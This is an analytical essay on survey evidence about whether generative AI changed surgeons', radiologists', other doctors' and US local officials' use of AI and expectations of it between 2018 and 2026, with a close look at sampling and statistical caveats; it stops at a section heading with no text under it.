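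The congress could explain the entire 30-point rise in awareness only if about 45 of the 148 respondents in 2024 knew of AI courses solely because of it. That seems like a lot, particularly as some people came to the survey through social media. The congress could explain the entire 10-point rise in attendance if just 15 of the 148 had taken their first AI course there.

The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either one is. The safest comparisons are those that neither event would obviously affect, such as surgeons' preference for AI that does paperwork over AI that performs surgery.

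### Was generative AI "very likely" the reason?

The researchers could not use either of the usual methods to estimate what surgeons would have answered without generative AI. It had reached almost all surgeons by 2024, leaving too few others for comparison, and a single earlier survey could not show a trend to extend. The two surveys would give the same results whether awareness jumped suddenly in 2023 or rose steadily by ten points a year. They therefore cannot establish the "steady increase" in awareness that Arboit and colleagues describe.

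Their own paper mentions several other developments that could have changed surgeons' views. AI that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopy had become standard care, supported by randomised trials. Surgical associations, including the EAES, were promoting educational events about AI. More courses would raise awareness of them even if surgeons were no more curious about AI than before. ChatGPT may have prompted some of the new courses and so contributed indirectly to that awareness.

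Chatbots produce text, so a surgeon who has watched one draft a letter has good reason to expect AI to help with administration, but no particular reason to expect a robot that operates. Interest in administrative AI did rise more than interest in any other application for which the researchers reported a significant change, while interest in automated surgery fell. This is what we would expect if chatbots had shaped surgeons' ideas about AI. General enthusiasm about AI is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised interest in automated surgery too. But interest in surgical vision also rose, by 0.27 points compared with 0.63 for administration, and chatbots do little to explain that. More natural explanations are progress in software that interprets surgical video and a congress attended largely by surgeons who operate by camera.

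Comparing users with non-users in the 2024 survey would not establish whether generative AI changed what surgeons know about AI or expect from it. Only about 41 surgeons had not used generative AI, against 107 who had, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to 18 points between groups of that size. Surgeons who already expected a lot from AI were also probably the quickest to try ChatGPT.

"Very likely" therefore fairly describes generative AI's influence on surgeons' interest in administrative AI, but it is too cautious for their use of chatbots, which could not have happened without generative AI. Generative AI is one of several plausible causes of the awareness of courses. The earlier forecasts for AI in surgery are much weaker evidence, since surgeons could have given the same answers in 2024 even if their beliefs had not changed since 2021.

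## What changed among radiologists, who had AI tools already?

Some radiologists were using AI to read scans years before ChatGPT, whereas surgeons' use of chatbots started from zero. The European Society of Radiology surveyed its members in 2018 and 2024 and asked 15 of the same questions both times. The share using AI clinically more than doubled, from 20.4% to 47.9%, while the share who expected AI to create jobs for radiologists fell from 32.3% to 20.1%. Use was already rising well before ChatGPT's release. The fall in optimism about jobs is harder to interpret because the 2024 survey included many non-radiologists.

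### The same questions in 2018 and 2024

*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reported the first survey, which ran in November and early December 2018. The society emailed about 24,000 members, and 675 (2.8%) completed the questionnaire. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reported the repeat survey, which ran from January to March 2024 and drew 572 complete responses from about 28,000 members (2.0%). The researchers added 13 questions, including several on LLMs.

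About 98% of the 2018 respondents were radiologists or residents, compared with 76% in 2024. The share fell because the society had also promoted the 2024 survey to radiographers, who operate the scanners, and because more physicists and people from other fields replied.

The table shows answers to some of the repeated questions. The intervals for the differences use the same formula as the comparison of surgeons, so they account for chance but not for the change in who answered.

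| Share of respondents who | 2018 | 2024 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in clinical practice | 20.4% | 47.9% | +27.5 (22.4 to 32.6) |
| Expected more jobs for radiologists | 32.3% | 20.1% | −12.2 (−17.0 to −7.4) |
| Expected fewer jobs | 23.3% | 28.3% | +5.0 (0.2 to 9.9) |
| Expected AI to increase reporting work | 36.7% | 47.2% | +10.5 (5.0 to 15.9) |
| Thought radiologists alone would be legally responsible for AI output | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−2.0 to 9.1) |
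| Wanted education in technical methods | 17.6% | 24.8% | +7.2 (2.6 to 11.8) |

Views on responsibility changed little, and chance could explain all of the differences between 2018 and 2024. Apart from those who held radiologists alone responsible, the largest group expected several parties to share responsibility (41.0% in 2018 and 36.9% in 2024). About one in ten chose the AI's developers in each year.

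Respondents also wanted broadly the same education in both surveys. They most often chose AI's advantages and limitations (68.6% and 71.7%), followed by its clinical use (58.1% and 62.4%). Interest in technical methods, such as how machine-learning algorithms work, rose, while interest in "how to get into the driver's seat" in using AI fell from 33.8% to 23.4%. Zanardo and colleagues interpret this as a need to learn how AI works once people are already using it. But respondents in 2018 could choose only two subjects, and the 2024 totals are consistent with the same limit, so one subject may have lost votes because another gained them.

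Even a repeated question can produce a false trend. In 2018, 64.7% of respondents thought radiologists should spend any time saved by AI on talking to other clinicians, compared with 39.9% in 2024. But the 675 respondents in 2018 gave 1,032 answers to this question, while the 572 respondents in 2024 gave exactly 572. People could evidently pick several answers in 2018 and only one in 2024, which would lower the percentages even if nobody had changed their mind.

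### Use was rising before ChatGPT

The society ran another survey in between, from January to March 2022, ending about eight months before ChatGPT's release. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports that 276 of the 690 radiologists who replied (40%) had practical clinical experience with AI.

Taken at face value, the three surveys show use growing by about six percentage points a year between late 2018 and early 2022, and by about four points a year from then until early 2024. The apparent slowdown could be due to chance, but there is no clear sign that growth sped up after ChatGPT's release.

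The 2022 survey asked a different question from the other two, though. In 2018 and 2024 the society asked whether people were using "AI-based products or services" in their clinical practice. In 2022 it asked about working experience with certified algorithms in routine care, not research. "Experience" could include radiologists who had tried a product and stopped, which would make the 2022 figure too high for this comparison and hide some later growth. Restricting the question to certified products would make it too low. The 2022 survey also went only to radiologists, and its response rate was 2.5%. Becker and colleagues warn that it cannot show the true proportion of European radiologists using AI. Among countries with at least 20 respondents, the share with experience of AI ranged from 11% in Turkey to 70% in the Netherlands, so the overall share also depends on which countries the respondents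 came from.

The 2018 respondents' plans give another estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. In that survey, 20.4% already used AI and another 30.4% planned to. If all of those planning to use it had done so and nobody else had started, use would have reached 50.8%, close to the 47.9% found in 2024. The match may be partly luck, because people often fail to carry out such plans and different people answered in 2024. Still, radiologists were expecting growth on roughly this scale four years before ChatGPT's release.

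The change in respondents could not have produced all of the rise in use. If radiologists and residents had stayed at 20.4% and every radiographer, physicist and other newcomer had used AI, the total for 2024 would have been about 39%, not 47.9%. And not all radiographers used AI. In *R-AI-diographers*, Stogiannos, Walsh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,206 European radiographers in the summer of 2023 and found that half had never used it, as far as they knew.

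Records of specific products are firmer evidence of growth before ChatGPT than answers to a question about "AI". For *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (2023), van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues asked a contact person at each Dutch hospital organisation they could reach which commercial AI products its radiology department used. They did this each spring from 2020 to 2022, and counted only products on a list of AI software certified for sale in Europe.

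| Netherlands | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments that replied | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Departments using AI | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Products installed, counting each department separately | 19 | 38 | 68 |
| Different products in use | 7 | 18 | 34 |

The share of responding departments that used AI more than doubled, from 33% to 70%. That exaggerates the growth, because departments without AI tended to stop replying after the first year. But the number of departments using AI also rose, from 14 to 23, and the number of installations more than tripled, which dropouts cannot explain. By 2022, the departments that used AI had an average of three products each, mostly for tasks such as finding lung nodules, diagnosing strokes and estimating bone age. Six departments had stopped using a product. The Netherlands has an unusually strong AI industry, so other countries may have been slower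 to adopt AI.

American surveys are less conclusive. Ridley, in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?*, reported that 33.5% of respondents to an American College of Radiology survey in spring 2020 used AI. The 493 users were only 26% of the 1,861 respondents, so the reported percentage presumably leaves out people who skipped the question. The researchers also suspected that some respondents had counted older software for detecting breast abnormalities as AI. According to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, use of "some form of AI" rose from 42% in 2022 to 49% in 2023. That increase was slightly faster than the European average, and ChatGPT was released between the two measurements. But "some form of AI" could include a chatbot, so the rise does not show that radiologists were adopting more software for reading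 scans.

### Did radiologists become less optimistic about jobs?

Zanardo and colleagues call the 2024 respondents "slightly less optimistic" about jobs in their abstract, but report "no relevant change" in that opinion in their conclusion.

In 2018, 218 people expected AI to create jobs for radiologists and 157 expected it to reduce them. In 2024, 115 expected more jobs and 162 expected fewer. These numbers support the abstract, though "slightly" is arguably too weak, since the share expecting more jobs fell by more than a third. Optimism fell more than pessimism grew, and the largest group in both years, those who expected no effect on the number of jobs, rose from 44.4% to 51.6%.

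Whether pessimism grew depends partly on the statistical test. Zanardo and colleagues highlighted a difference only when the 95% intervals for the two years did not overlap. The intervals for the share expecting fewer jobs did overlap, at 20.1% to 26.6% in 2018 and 24.7% to 32.2% in 2024. But this rule is stricter than the usual test. It in effect adds the two margins of error, 3.2 and 3.7 points, and requires a difference of about 6.9 points. The usual test combines them as √(3.2² + 3.7²), or about 4.9 points, because chance is unlikely to push one estimate up and the other down by its full margin at the same time. The observed rise of 5.0 points just exceeds that, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of answers compared, so it is weak evidence of greater pessimism. The 12-point fall in optimism is well above both thresholds.

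The question also had a moving time window ("the next 5–10 years"), which could account for some of the change.

Experience with AI is a plausible reason for radiologists' lower hopes. The share of respondents who expected AI to increase radiologists' reporting work rose from 36.7% to 47.2%, a change that Zanardo and colleagues left out of their table comparing the two years. By then many radiologists knew from practice that AI did not necessarily save time. Among the 185 radiologists in the 2022 survey who used AI to help with diagnosis, only 22.7% said it had reduced the workload, while 69.8% said it had not. Becker and colleagues contrast this with the 51% who had expected a reduction in 2018, but that figure counts only respondents who expected any effect; the share of all respondents was 37.9%. These radiologists had used specialist software before ChatGPT was released, so their experience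 could have lowered expectations without generative AI.

People who used AI were, if anything, more hopeful about jobs, which counts against this explanation. In 2024, 23.7% of users expected more jobs, compared with 16.8% of non-users, though the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Zanardo and colleagues suggest that direct experience may reduce fear of job losses, but optimists may just as well have adopted AI sooner. Even users in 2024 were less optimistic than the average respondent in 2018, so non-users alone did not cause the fall in optimism.

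### Could different respondents explain the fall?

People who were neither radiologists nor radiology residents made up 1.3% of respondents in 2018 and 23.6% in 2024, according to Zanardo and colleagues. If these newcomers were gloomier about radiologists' jobs, the total could have fallen without any radiologist becoming less optimistic. The paper does not report answers on jobs by profession, but it is possible to test the most extreme case:

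1. Radiologists and residents made up 76.4% of the 2024 respondents. Suppose that 32.3% of them expected more jobs, as in 2018.
2. Suppose that none of the other 23.6% did.
3. The total would then be 0.764 × 32.3%, or about 24.7%.

The survey found 20.1%. Even on this extreme assumption, the newcomers would account for 7.6 points of the 12.2-point fall. The remaining 4.6 points only slightly exceed their margin of error of about 4.2, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

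The assumption that no newcomer expected more jobs is almost certainly too extreme. In the radiographers' survey by Stogiannos and colleagues, 32.3% expected AI to increase job and career opportunities, the same as the share of ESR respondents who expected more jobs in 2018. If the newcomers to the 2024 ESR survey had answered like that, only about 16% of the radiologists and residents could have expected more jobs, a larger fall than the headline figures show. However, the radiographers were answering about their own careers, and they might expect AI to create work for radiographers but take it from radiologists.

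The calculation also treats residents the same as qualified radiologists. The share of residents rose too, from 3.9% to 15.2%, and people at the start of a career may worry more about being replaced. The changed mix of professions could explain the entire fall, but only if practically none of the 222 people who were not qualified radiologists expected more jobs. If none of them did, the total would have been 61.2% of 32.3%, or 19.8%, slightly below the 20.1% found. If they had been half as likely as radiologists to expect more jobs, the total would have been about 26%. The changed mix probably explains some of the fall, but not all of it.

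No calculation of this kind can correct for self-selection by the radiologists who chose to reply. With a response rate of 2%, small changes in who replies matter. If optimism had stayed at its 2018 level, about 185 of the 572 respondents in 2024 would have expected more jobs, instead of 115. The difference is 70 people, out of 28,000 the society invited. The 2018 survey may have attracted enthusiasts for a new technology, while the 2024 survey may have attracted more people with a complaint about a product they had to use every day. Such a shift in respondents would produce the same headline figures as a change of opinion among radiologists in general.

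Zanardo and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably do not represent the society's members. They still suggest that the low response rate is an indirect sign that fear of AI is not spreading, because worried members would have used the survey to say so. That inference is weak, since they also suggest that members may have ignored the survey because they were tired of surveys or felt they knew too little about AI. Worried members could have had either reason too.

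### What radiologists did with large language models

The 2024 survey asked about LLMs for the first time. In their practice, 4.7% of respondents used them often and 21.7% occasionally. Another 52.3% did not use them but were interested in doing so, and 21.3% were not interested. The combined 26.4% who used LLMs is far below the 72.4% of surgeons who reported having used generative AI a few months later, but the radiology question was about use in people's practice, so someone who used ChatGPT only at home could have answered no.

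The 151 people who used LLMs mostly used them for academic work, with 64.9% choosing research and scientific writing and 53.0% choosing literature reviews. Between 11% and 13% chose each of three clinical uses: risk assessment, image annotation and reporting, and screening or diagnosis. According to Zanardo and colleagues, no product certified for medical use contained an LLM at the time, so any clinical use was "unauthorized" and the user was liable. Among all respondents, 55.6% were concerned about reliability and bias.

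Chatbots probably don't account for much of the rise in clinical AI use. Respondents may have counted ChatGPT as an "AI-based product", but at most 54 people used an LLM for one of the three clinical purposes. Even if all 54 used no other AI, removing them would leave 38.5% of respondents using AI in clinical practice, still almost twice the share in 2018.

Radiologists also did not show the growing interest in using AI for paperwork that surgeons did. In both years the society asked people to pick up to three of the most relevant uses of AI in radiology. The option closest to what an LLM does well was support for structured reporting, in which radiologists record findings in a standard format. In 2018, 27.9% chose it, and in 2024, 28.1% did. The largest increase was for optimising imaging protocols, meaning the settings for a scan, which went from 19.0% to 39.7%. Radiographers work with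 those settings every day, so their arrival in the survey probably contributed. Structured reporting is narrower than administration in general, but if chatbots had changed radiologists' ideas of what AI is for, it is the option most likely to have risen.

More recent British figures show the same emphasis on images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* summarises a workforce census to which every UK radiology department responded. In 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024. The most common use was pointing out features of interest on scans, which 58% of departments did, while only 11% used AI to draft reports. Of the departments that used it for drafting, 24% said it reduced their workload, a higher share than for any other use of AI in radiology.

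## How far did doctors in general take up AI after 2022?

Radiologists could buy AI products years before ChatGPT, but most other doctors had little AI to use at work. In several surveys from the first fifteen months after ChatGPT's release, about a fifth of respondents used chatbots professionally. By early 2026, 72% of the doctors in a large survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) used AI for at least one task. The AMA reported 81% because it also counted doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

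The AMA began this series in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, so it can show how adoption went but not what the release changed. An older AMA study with different questions and a small German survey of hospital doctors provide a starting point from before ChatGPT.

### The first fifteen months

Temsah, Aljamaan and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Future of Digital Health*, reported one of the earliest surveys, which ran from 21 February to 6 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 1,057 healthcare workers they questioned in Saudi Arabia, 18.4% had used ChatGPT for healthcare purposes. Among the rest, 84.1% expected to use it in future.

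About half of the respondents (50.9%) were unfamiliar with ChatGPT, yet 75.1% were at least somewhat comfortable with using it in their practice, so at least a quarter were comfortable with a tool they were unfamiliar with. The question about future use also allowed only yes or no, so respondents could not say they were unsure.

Temsah and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, WhatsApp, email and personal contacts. Fewer than half were physicians, and 31.4% were interns or students, so the 18.4% does not describe doctors alone. Saudis are also unusually keen on AI. In an international survey that Temsah and colleagues cite, 76% of Saudis thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, the second-highest share among the countries surveyed.

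In August 2023, AMA (2023) asked 1,081 American doctors whether they used ChatGPT, Bard or another commercial LLM in their work. Of these, 5% did so often and 17% occasionally. Another 6% had tried one but did not intend to use it again.

Use was almost the same at a large New York health system that November and December. Solmonovich, Kouba and colleagues (2025), in *Physician awareness of, interest in, and current use of artificial intelligence*, found that 21.0% of 562 physicians used LLM-based assistants. Far more had heard of them (89.7%) or were interested in using them (97.2%). Interest was so high partly because doctors counted as interested if they chose "somewhat interested" for any one of seven uses. Since more doctors were interested than aware, at least 42 were interested in assistants they had not been aware of.

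Doctors who were interested in AI assistants or had heard of them often did not use them. Of the New York doctors, 63.1% were very interested in an assistant for documentation and dictation, but only 39 of the 562 (7%) used one for this. Fully qualified doctors were more likely than trainees to have heard of the assistants (92.2% against 84.2%) but less likely to use them (17.4% against 28.8%).

Use also varied between specialties, from 3 of 44 anaesthetists to 19 of 41 specialists in internal medicine. Solmonovich and colleagues asked department heads and training leaders to pass the survey on, so the overall figure depends partly on which of them did so.

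A survey of British GPs in February 2024 found that 20% had used generative AI in clinical practice. The four results (18.4%, 22%, 21.0% and 20%) are similar, but they cannot show whether use grew over the year. They come from three countries, and the Saudi and British surveys counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for the purpose, while the American ones asked about current use. They do make it unlikely that most doctors had adopted chatbots by early 2024. Some groups were well ahead. In a survey of 138 American psychiatrists in October 2023, 44% had used ChatGPT's free model to help with clinical questions (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*).

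### How 72% became 81%

The AMA repeated its survey with 1,183 doctors in autumn 2024 and 1,692 in January and February 2026. Each time, it showed doctors a list of AI uses, such as drafting visit notes or assisting with diagnosis, and asked which they currently used in their practice. In 2023, a doctor who used none could tick "none of the above". In 2024, the AMA added an option for doctors who did not know which uses were available in their practice, and counted those doctors in its headline figure.

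| Share of doctors who | August 2023 | Autumn 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for at least one listed task | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Were unsure what their practice offered | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Used AI for none of the tasks | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA headline figure (first two rows added) | 38% | 66% | 81% |

A chart in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) labels the 81% as "any awareness or use". ("Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's term for AI.) But the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes it as the share of physicians who "use AI in their practices" and does not mention the unsure group. A year earlier, Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, reported on the AMA's news site that use had risen by 78%, from 38% to 66%. Those two percentages give a rise of 74%.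 Counting only users, the rise was from 38% to 48%, or 26%.

The correction changes the timing of the rise more than its size. The headline figures show adoption rising by 28 points between the first two surveys and by 15 between the last two. The corrected figures, which count only users, show rises of 10 and then 24 points, each with a margin of error of about four points. The surveys were each a little over a year apart, so adoption sped up after autumn 2024, whereas the headline figures show it slowing down. Over the whole period, the correction reduces the rise from 43 points to 34. The AMA's claim that use has doubled since 2023 is still nearly right.

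Some unsure doctors may have been using AI without recognising it, for example in the software that holds their patients' records. It is possible to work out how many of them would have to be users to overturn this conclusion:

1. Let *x* be the share of unsure doctors who really used AI, and suppose it was the same in both years.
2. Use in 2024 was then 48 + 18*x* percent, and use in 2026 was 72 + 9*x* percent.
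3. The first rise was 10 + 18*x* points and the second was 24 − 9*x* points.
4. The two are equal when *x* is 14 ÷ 27, or about 0.52.

For the first rise to be as large as the second, more than half of the unsure doctors would have to be users. That share would have to be even higher if the 38% for 2023 left out doctors who used AI without knowing it, because counting them would make the first rise smaller.

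The list of uses also grew, from 15 in 2024 to 17 in 2026, when the AMA added patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patients for training. A doctor who used AI only in these new ways would have counted as a user in 2026 but not before. The effect is probably small. Doctors reported an average of 2.3 uses each in 2026, and the seven most common uses, none of them new, account for about 1.8. The other ten account for the remaining 0.5, so on average roughly 5% of doctors reported each one. If the two new uses were typical of those ten, and half the doctors who ticked them used nothing else on the list, they would account for about five points of the 72%. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because doctors who used AI at all reported about three uses each.

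The average number of uses per doctor, which the AMA emphasises, rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. Nearly all of this rise came from more doctors using AI. Dividing the average by the share of doctors who use AI gives about 3.0 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026.

### What American doctors used AI for

The figures for single tasks avoid the problem of the unsure group, and they show where the growth came from. The table's 2023 and 2026 figures come from AMA, and most of its 2024 figures come from Henry.

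| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in points since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% | 33 |
| Summarising patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% | 20 |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% | 16 |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 13% | 21% | 28% | 15 |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 5% | 9% | 19% | 14 |
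| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% | 7 |
| Assisting with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% | 6 |

By 2026, more doctors used AI to summarise research than had used it for all 15 listed tasks combined in 2023. This use tripled between the last two surveys, which helps explain why adoption sped up. It is also among the easiest to start, because a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment guideline without entering patient details or waiting for a hospital to connect new software to its records.

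The five tasks for which doctors' use of AI grew fastest all involve summarising or writing text, which LLMs do well. Use grew least for translation and diagnosis, and software for both existed long before ChatGPT. This pattern resembles the surgeons' growing interest in AI for administration and is good evidence that generative AI drove most of the growth after 2023. However, this is an inference from the kind of task, because the AMA did not ask doctors whether the tool they used for each task was generative.

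Doctors' use of AI for paperwork grew much more than their desire for such help. In 2023, 54% were enthusiastic about AI for billing codes, charts and visit notes, more than for any other use. In 2026 the figure was 57% or 58%, while use had more than doubled. The demand predated the tools, since in 2018 British GPs already expected technology to take over documentation.

### Did American doctors expect more of AI?

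Between 2023 and 2026, the share of doctors who thought AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% to 76%. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points. Most of the rise came after autumn 2024, when the figure was 69%.

The AMA has published slightly different numbers for the first part of this rise. Henry gives 68% for 2024 and calls it a five-point increase, which implies 63% for 2023. The AMA's original 2023 report and its 2026 report both give 65% for that year. With a margin of error of nearly four points, a rise from 65% to 68% could be due to chance, but one from 63% to 68% probably is not. The increase between 2024 and 2026 holds whichever 2023 figure is used.

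The share of doctors using AI rose by half between autumn 2024 and early 2026, but the balance of excitement and concern hardly moved. The share who felt more excited than concerned about AI in their professional life went from 30% in 2023 to 35% in 2024 and 37% in 2026, though chance could explain the second rise. The share who were more concerned than excited fell from 29% to 25% and then to about 23%. About four in ten felt both equally each time.

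A change in who answered could also have raised these figures. In 2023, 49% of respondents said they adopted new technology before most of their peers, which is more than one would expect of typical doctors. Of these early adopters, 76% saw an advantage in AI, compared with 55% of the other respondents. A larger share of early adopters could explain the whole rise to 76% only if everyone in the 2026 sample were an early adopter, which is very unlikely, but a smaller increase in their share could account for a few percentage points.

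In 2026 the AMA also began counting some doctors who stopped partway through the survey, whereas in 2023 and 2024 it had counted only those who finished. All 1,692 doctors in the 2026 survey answered the question about patient care, but only 1,342 answered the one about use. If doctors who abandon a survey about AI tend to be less interested in it, including them would have lowered the 2026 figures for attitudes, and the real improvement would be slightly larger than the reported one.

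In 2026, the AMA also asked doctors about loss of skills for the first time, and 88% were at least mildly concerned. More doctors were concerned (a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale) about medical students and residents losing skills (70%) than about losing their own (28%). Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more likely to be concerned about their own skills than those with over thirty (35% against 21%). There are no earlier figures to show whether this concern grew as doctors began to use AI.

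### British general practitioners in 2024 and 2025

British researchers asked specifically about generative AI, so their surveys are easier to interpret than the AMA's, which covered a mixture of tools. For *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,006 GPs in February 2024. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 in January 2025. Both teams recruited through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors, and bought space in a regular survey that stops at about 1,000 responses.

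The share of GPs who had used generative AI in clinical practice rose from 20% (205) to 25% (249). The unrounded difference is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.0, so the real increase could have been very small. GPs were asked whether they had *ever* used such tools on purpose. As with surgeons' attendance at AI courses, the total could rise without any growth in regular use.

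The tools covered by the survey may also explain some of the increase. Blease and colleagues describe the two questionnaires as identical, but Kharko and colleagues write that theirs asked specifically about ChatGPT, Bard and Bing AI. In 2025, 44 GPs named Heidi Health, a product that turns a recorded consultation into notes. If those 44 used no other AI tool, excluding them leaves 205 users, the same number as in 2024. Some of them probably used ChatGPT too, so this is an extreme case. But the growth may have come largely from products made for doctors rather than from more GPs trying a general chatbot.

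Self-selection is a bigger problem for each year's percentages than for the comparison between years. In 2024, 19% of the GPs who received an email completed the survey, as did 4% of those who saw only an invitation on the website's homepage. Men were overrepresented in both samples, making up 53% of respondents in 2024 and 50% in 2025, compared with 42% of GPs nationally. Men were more likely than women to have used generative AI in 2024, which would have inflated that year's figure slightly. By 2025 this difference was no longer significant.

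Doctors who used the tools did so for much the same purposes in both years. The share of users who had written documentation with them was 29% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and the share who had asked them for possible diagnoses was 28% and then 27%. In 2025, 71% of users said the tools reduced their workload, though nobody measured whether they did.

British GPs mostly took up generative AI on their own initiative. In 2025, 11% said their employer had encouraged them to use it in the past year, 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 5% had received training from their employer. ChatGPT, which is not designed for clinical work, was by far the most common tool, used by 71% of those who used generative AI. In radiology, by contrast, departments had bought certified AI products.

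American doctors reported more training. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 73% had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those had received "a lot" from any source. The American question covered training from medical schools, professional societies and AI companies as well as employers, and this wider scope may explain most of the gap between the countries.

Many GPs in the 2024 survey had no firm expectations of generative AI. For each clinical task, at least one in five answered "don't know" when asked whether generative AI would improve it, and some wrote that they had never heard of the tools. Those with an opinion tended to expect more improvement in paperwork than in personal care, as GPs had in 2018. Overall, 59% agreed that generative AI would improve documentation and 40% that it would improve diagnostic accuracy, while 65% disagreed that it would improve empathy. More than half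 (54%) expected it to increase the risk of harm to patients.

### What surveys from before ChatGPT add

The AMA had asked about AI once before ChatGPT, in a study of digital tools. Its *Physicians’ Motivations and Key Requirements for Adopting Digital Health* (2022) reports that 18% of 1,300 doctors used AI to make their practice more efficient and 16% used it for clinical purposes. The difference between that 18% and the 38% of August 2023 can't simply be credited to ChatGPT, because the survey also changed. The 2022 question named two broad categories, while the 2023 question listed 15 specific tasks. A doctor who used translation software might not have thought of it as AI for "practice efficiencies" but would have recognised it on the list. The doctors also came from different sources, a WebMD survey panel in 2022 and the AMA's own database in 2023.

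In 2022, another 39% of doctors expected to start using AI for efficiency within a year. If all of them had done so, 57% would have been using it by autumn 2023, well above the 38% who reported any use that August. Radiologists' plans from 2018 had predicted later use well, but these plans were too optimistic, even though ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The AMA's latest forecast could also prove too optimistic. Among doctors in 2026 who thought AI summaries of research were relevant to their practice, 70% were already using them or expected to by the end of the year.

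Doctors took up video appointments faster than they have taken up AI. In the 2022 study, the share of doctors holding appointments by video rose from 28% in 2019 to 80% in 2022, as the pandemic kept patients away from doctors' offices. That is a rise of 52 percentage points in three years, compared with 34 points in about two and a half years for AI.

In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom and the doctors' association Hartmannbund asked hospital doctors the same question before and after ChatGPT's release. In June and early July 2022, 9% said their hospital used AI, for example to analyse medical images (Bitkom, *In Praxis und Klinik*, 2022). In early 2025, 18% said so (Bitkom, *KI in fast jeder siebten Praxis und vielen Kliniken im Einsatz*, 2025).

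Only 166 hospital doctors answered in 2022 and 227 in 2025. Even with random samples, the nine-point rise would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. The samples were not random. The first consisted of Hartmannbund members, and Bitkom describes the second as unrepresentative. Several respondents could also have worked at the same hospital.

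The increase in AI use is probably real and not just a result of the second group working at more modern hospitals, since the use of other technology showed no general rise. In the two sets of slides titled *Digitalisierung in Praxis und Klinik* (Rohleder, 2022; Wintergerst, 2025), the share of doctors whose hospital used digital consent forms was 20% both times, and the share who consulted colleagues remotely fell from 32% to 28%. The share for surgical robots rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance.

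It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused this change. The example in the question was image analysis, a market that was already growing before 2022. The question was also about the hospital's equipment, not the doctor's own habits, so a doctor who used ChatGPT privately to draft letters had no obvious reason to say yes. German doctors were also becoming more favourable to digital technology before the release. The share who saw digitalisation as an opportunity for healthcare rose by nine percentage points from 2020 to 2022, to 76%, and by only five points over the next three years.

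Demand for AI in German hospitals appears to have changed very little. The share of hospital doctors who had no AI at their hospital but thought it would be useful fell from 54% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Adding the doctors whose hospitals already had AI brings the totals to 63% in 2022 and 65% in 2025.

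## Did elected officials and AI researchers change their expectations?

The before-and-after surveys of surgeons, radiologists and German hospital doctors were between two and a half and more than five years apart, so many things besides ChatGPT could also have affected the answers. Two other groups answered the same questions twice, little more than a year apart: American local officials in spring 2022 and spring 2023, and AI researchers in summer 2022 and October 2023. The officials became more pessimistic about AI's effects. The researchers expected AI to advance sooner, but on average they thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were slightly less likely than before.

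### Local officials on AI's effects up to 2100

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for researchers, drew a new random sample for each survey. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

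The officials judged whether AI would have a positive or negative overall effect on the United States "from now until 2100". In 2022 about as many expected a positive effect as a negative one, but a year later more than twice as many expected a negative effect as a positive one. The intervals in the table use the same formula as the earlier comparisons and assume that everyone in each sample answered.

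| Share of officials who | 2022 | 2023 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a good overall effect by 2100 | 37% | 22% | −15 (−20.5 to −9.5) |
| Expected a bad overall effect by 2100 | 35% | 55% | +20 (14.0 to 26.0) |
| Thought the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% | +18 (12.3 to 23.7) |
| Thought so, among Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 (17.2 to 32.8) |
| Thought so, among Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 (0.9 to 17.1) |

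Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in pessimism. The forecast period ended in 2100 both times, so this comparison also avoids the moving time window that complicates the surgeons' forecasts.

Hatz and colleagues also randomly assigned some officials to read a reminder, before answering this question, that children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. The reminder raised the average answer by 0.12 on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.27. This difference was not significant, and the reminder cannot account for a large shift towards pessimism.

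### Could different officials explain the change?

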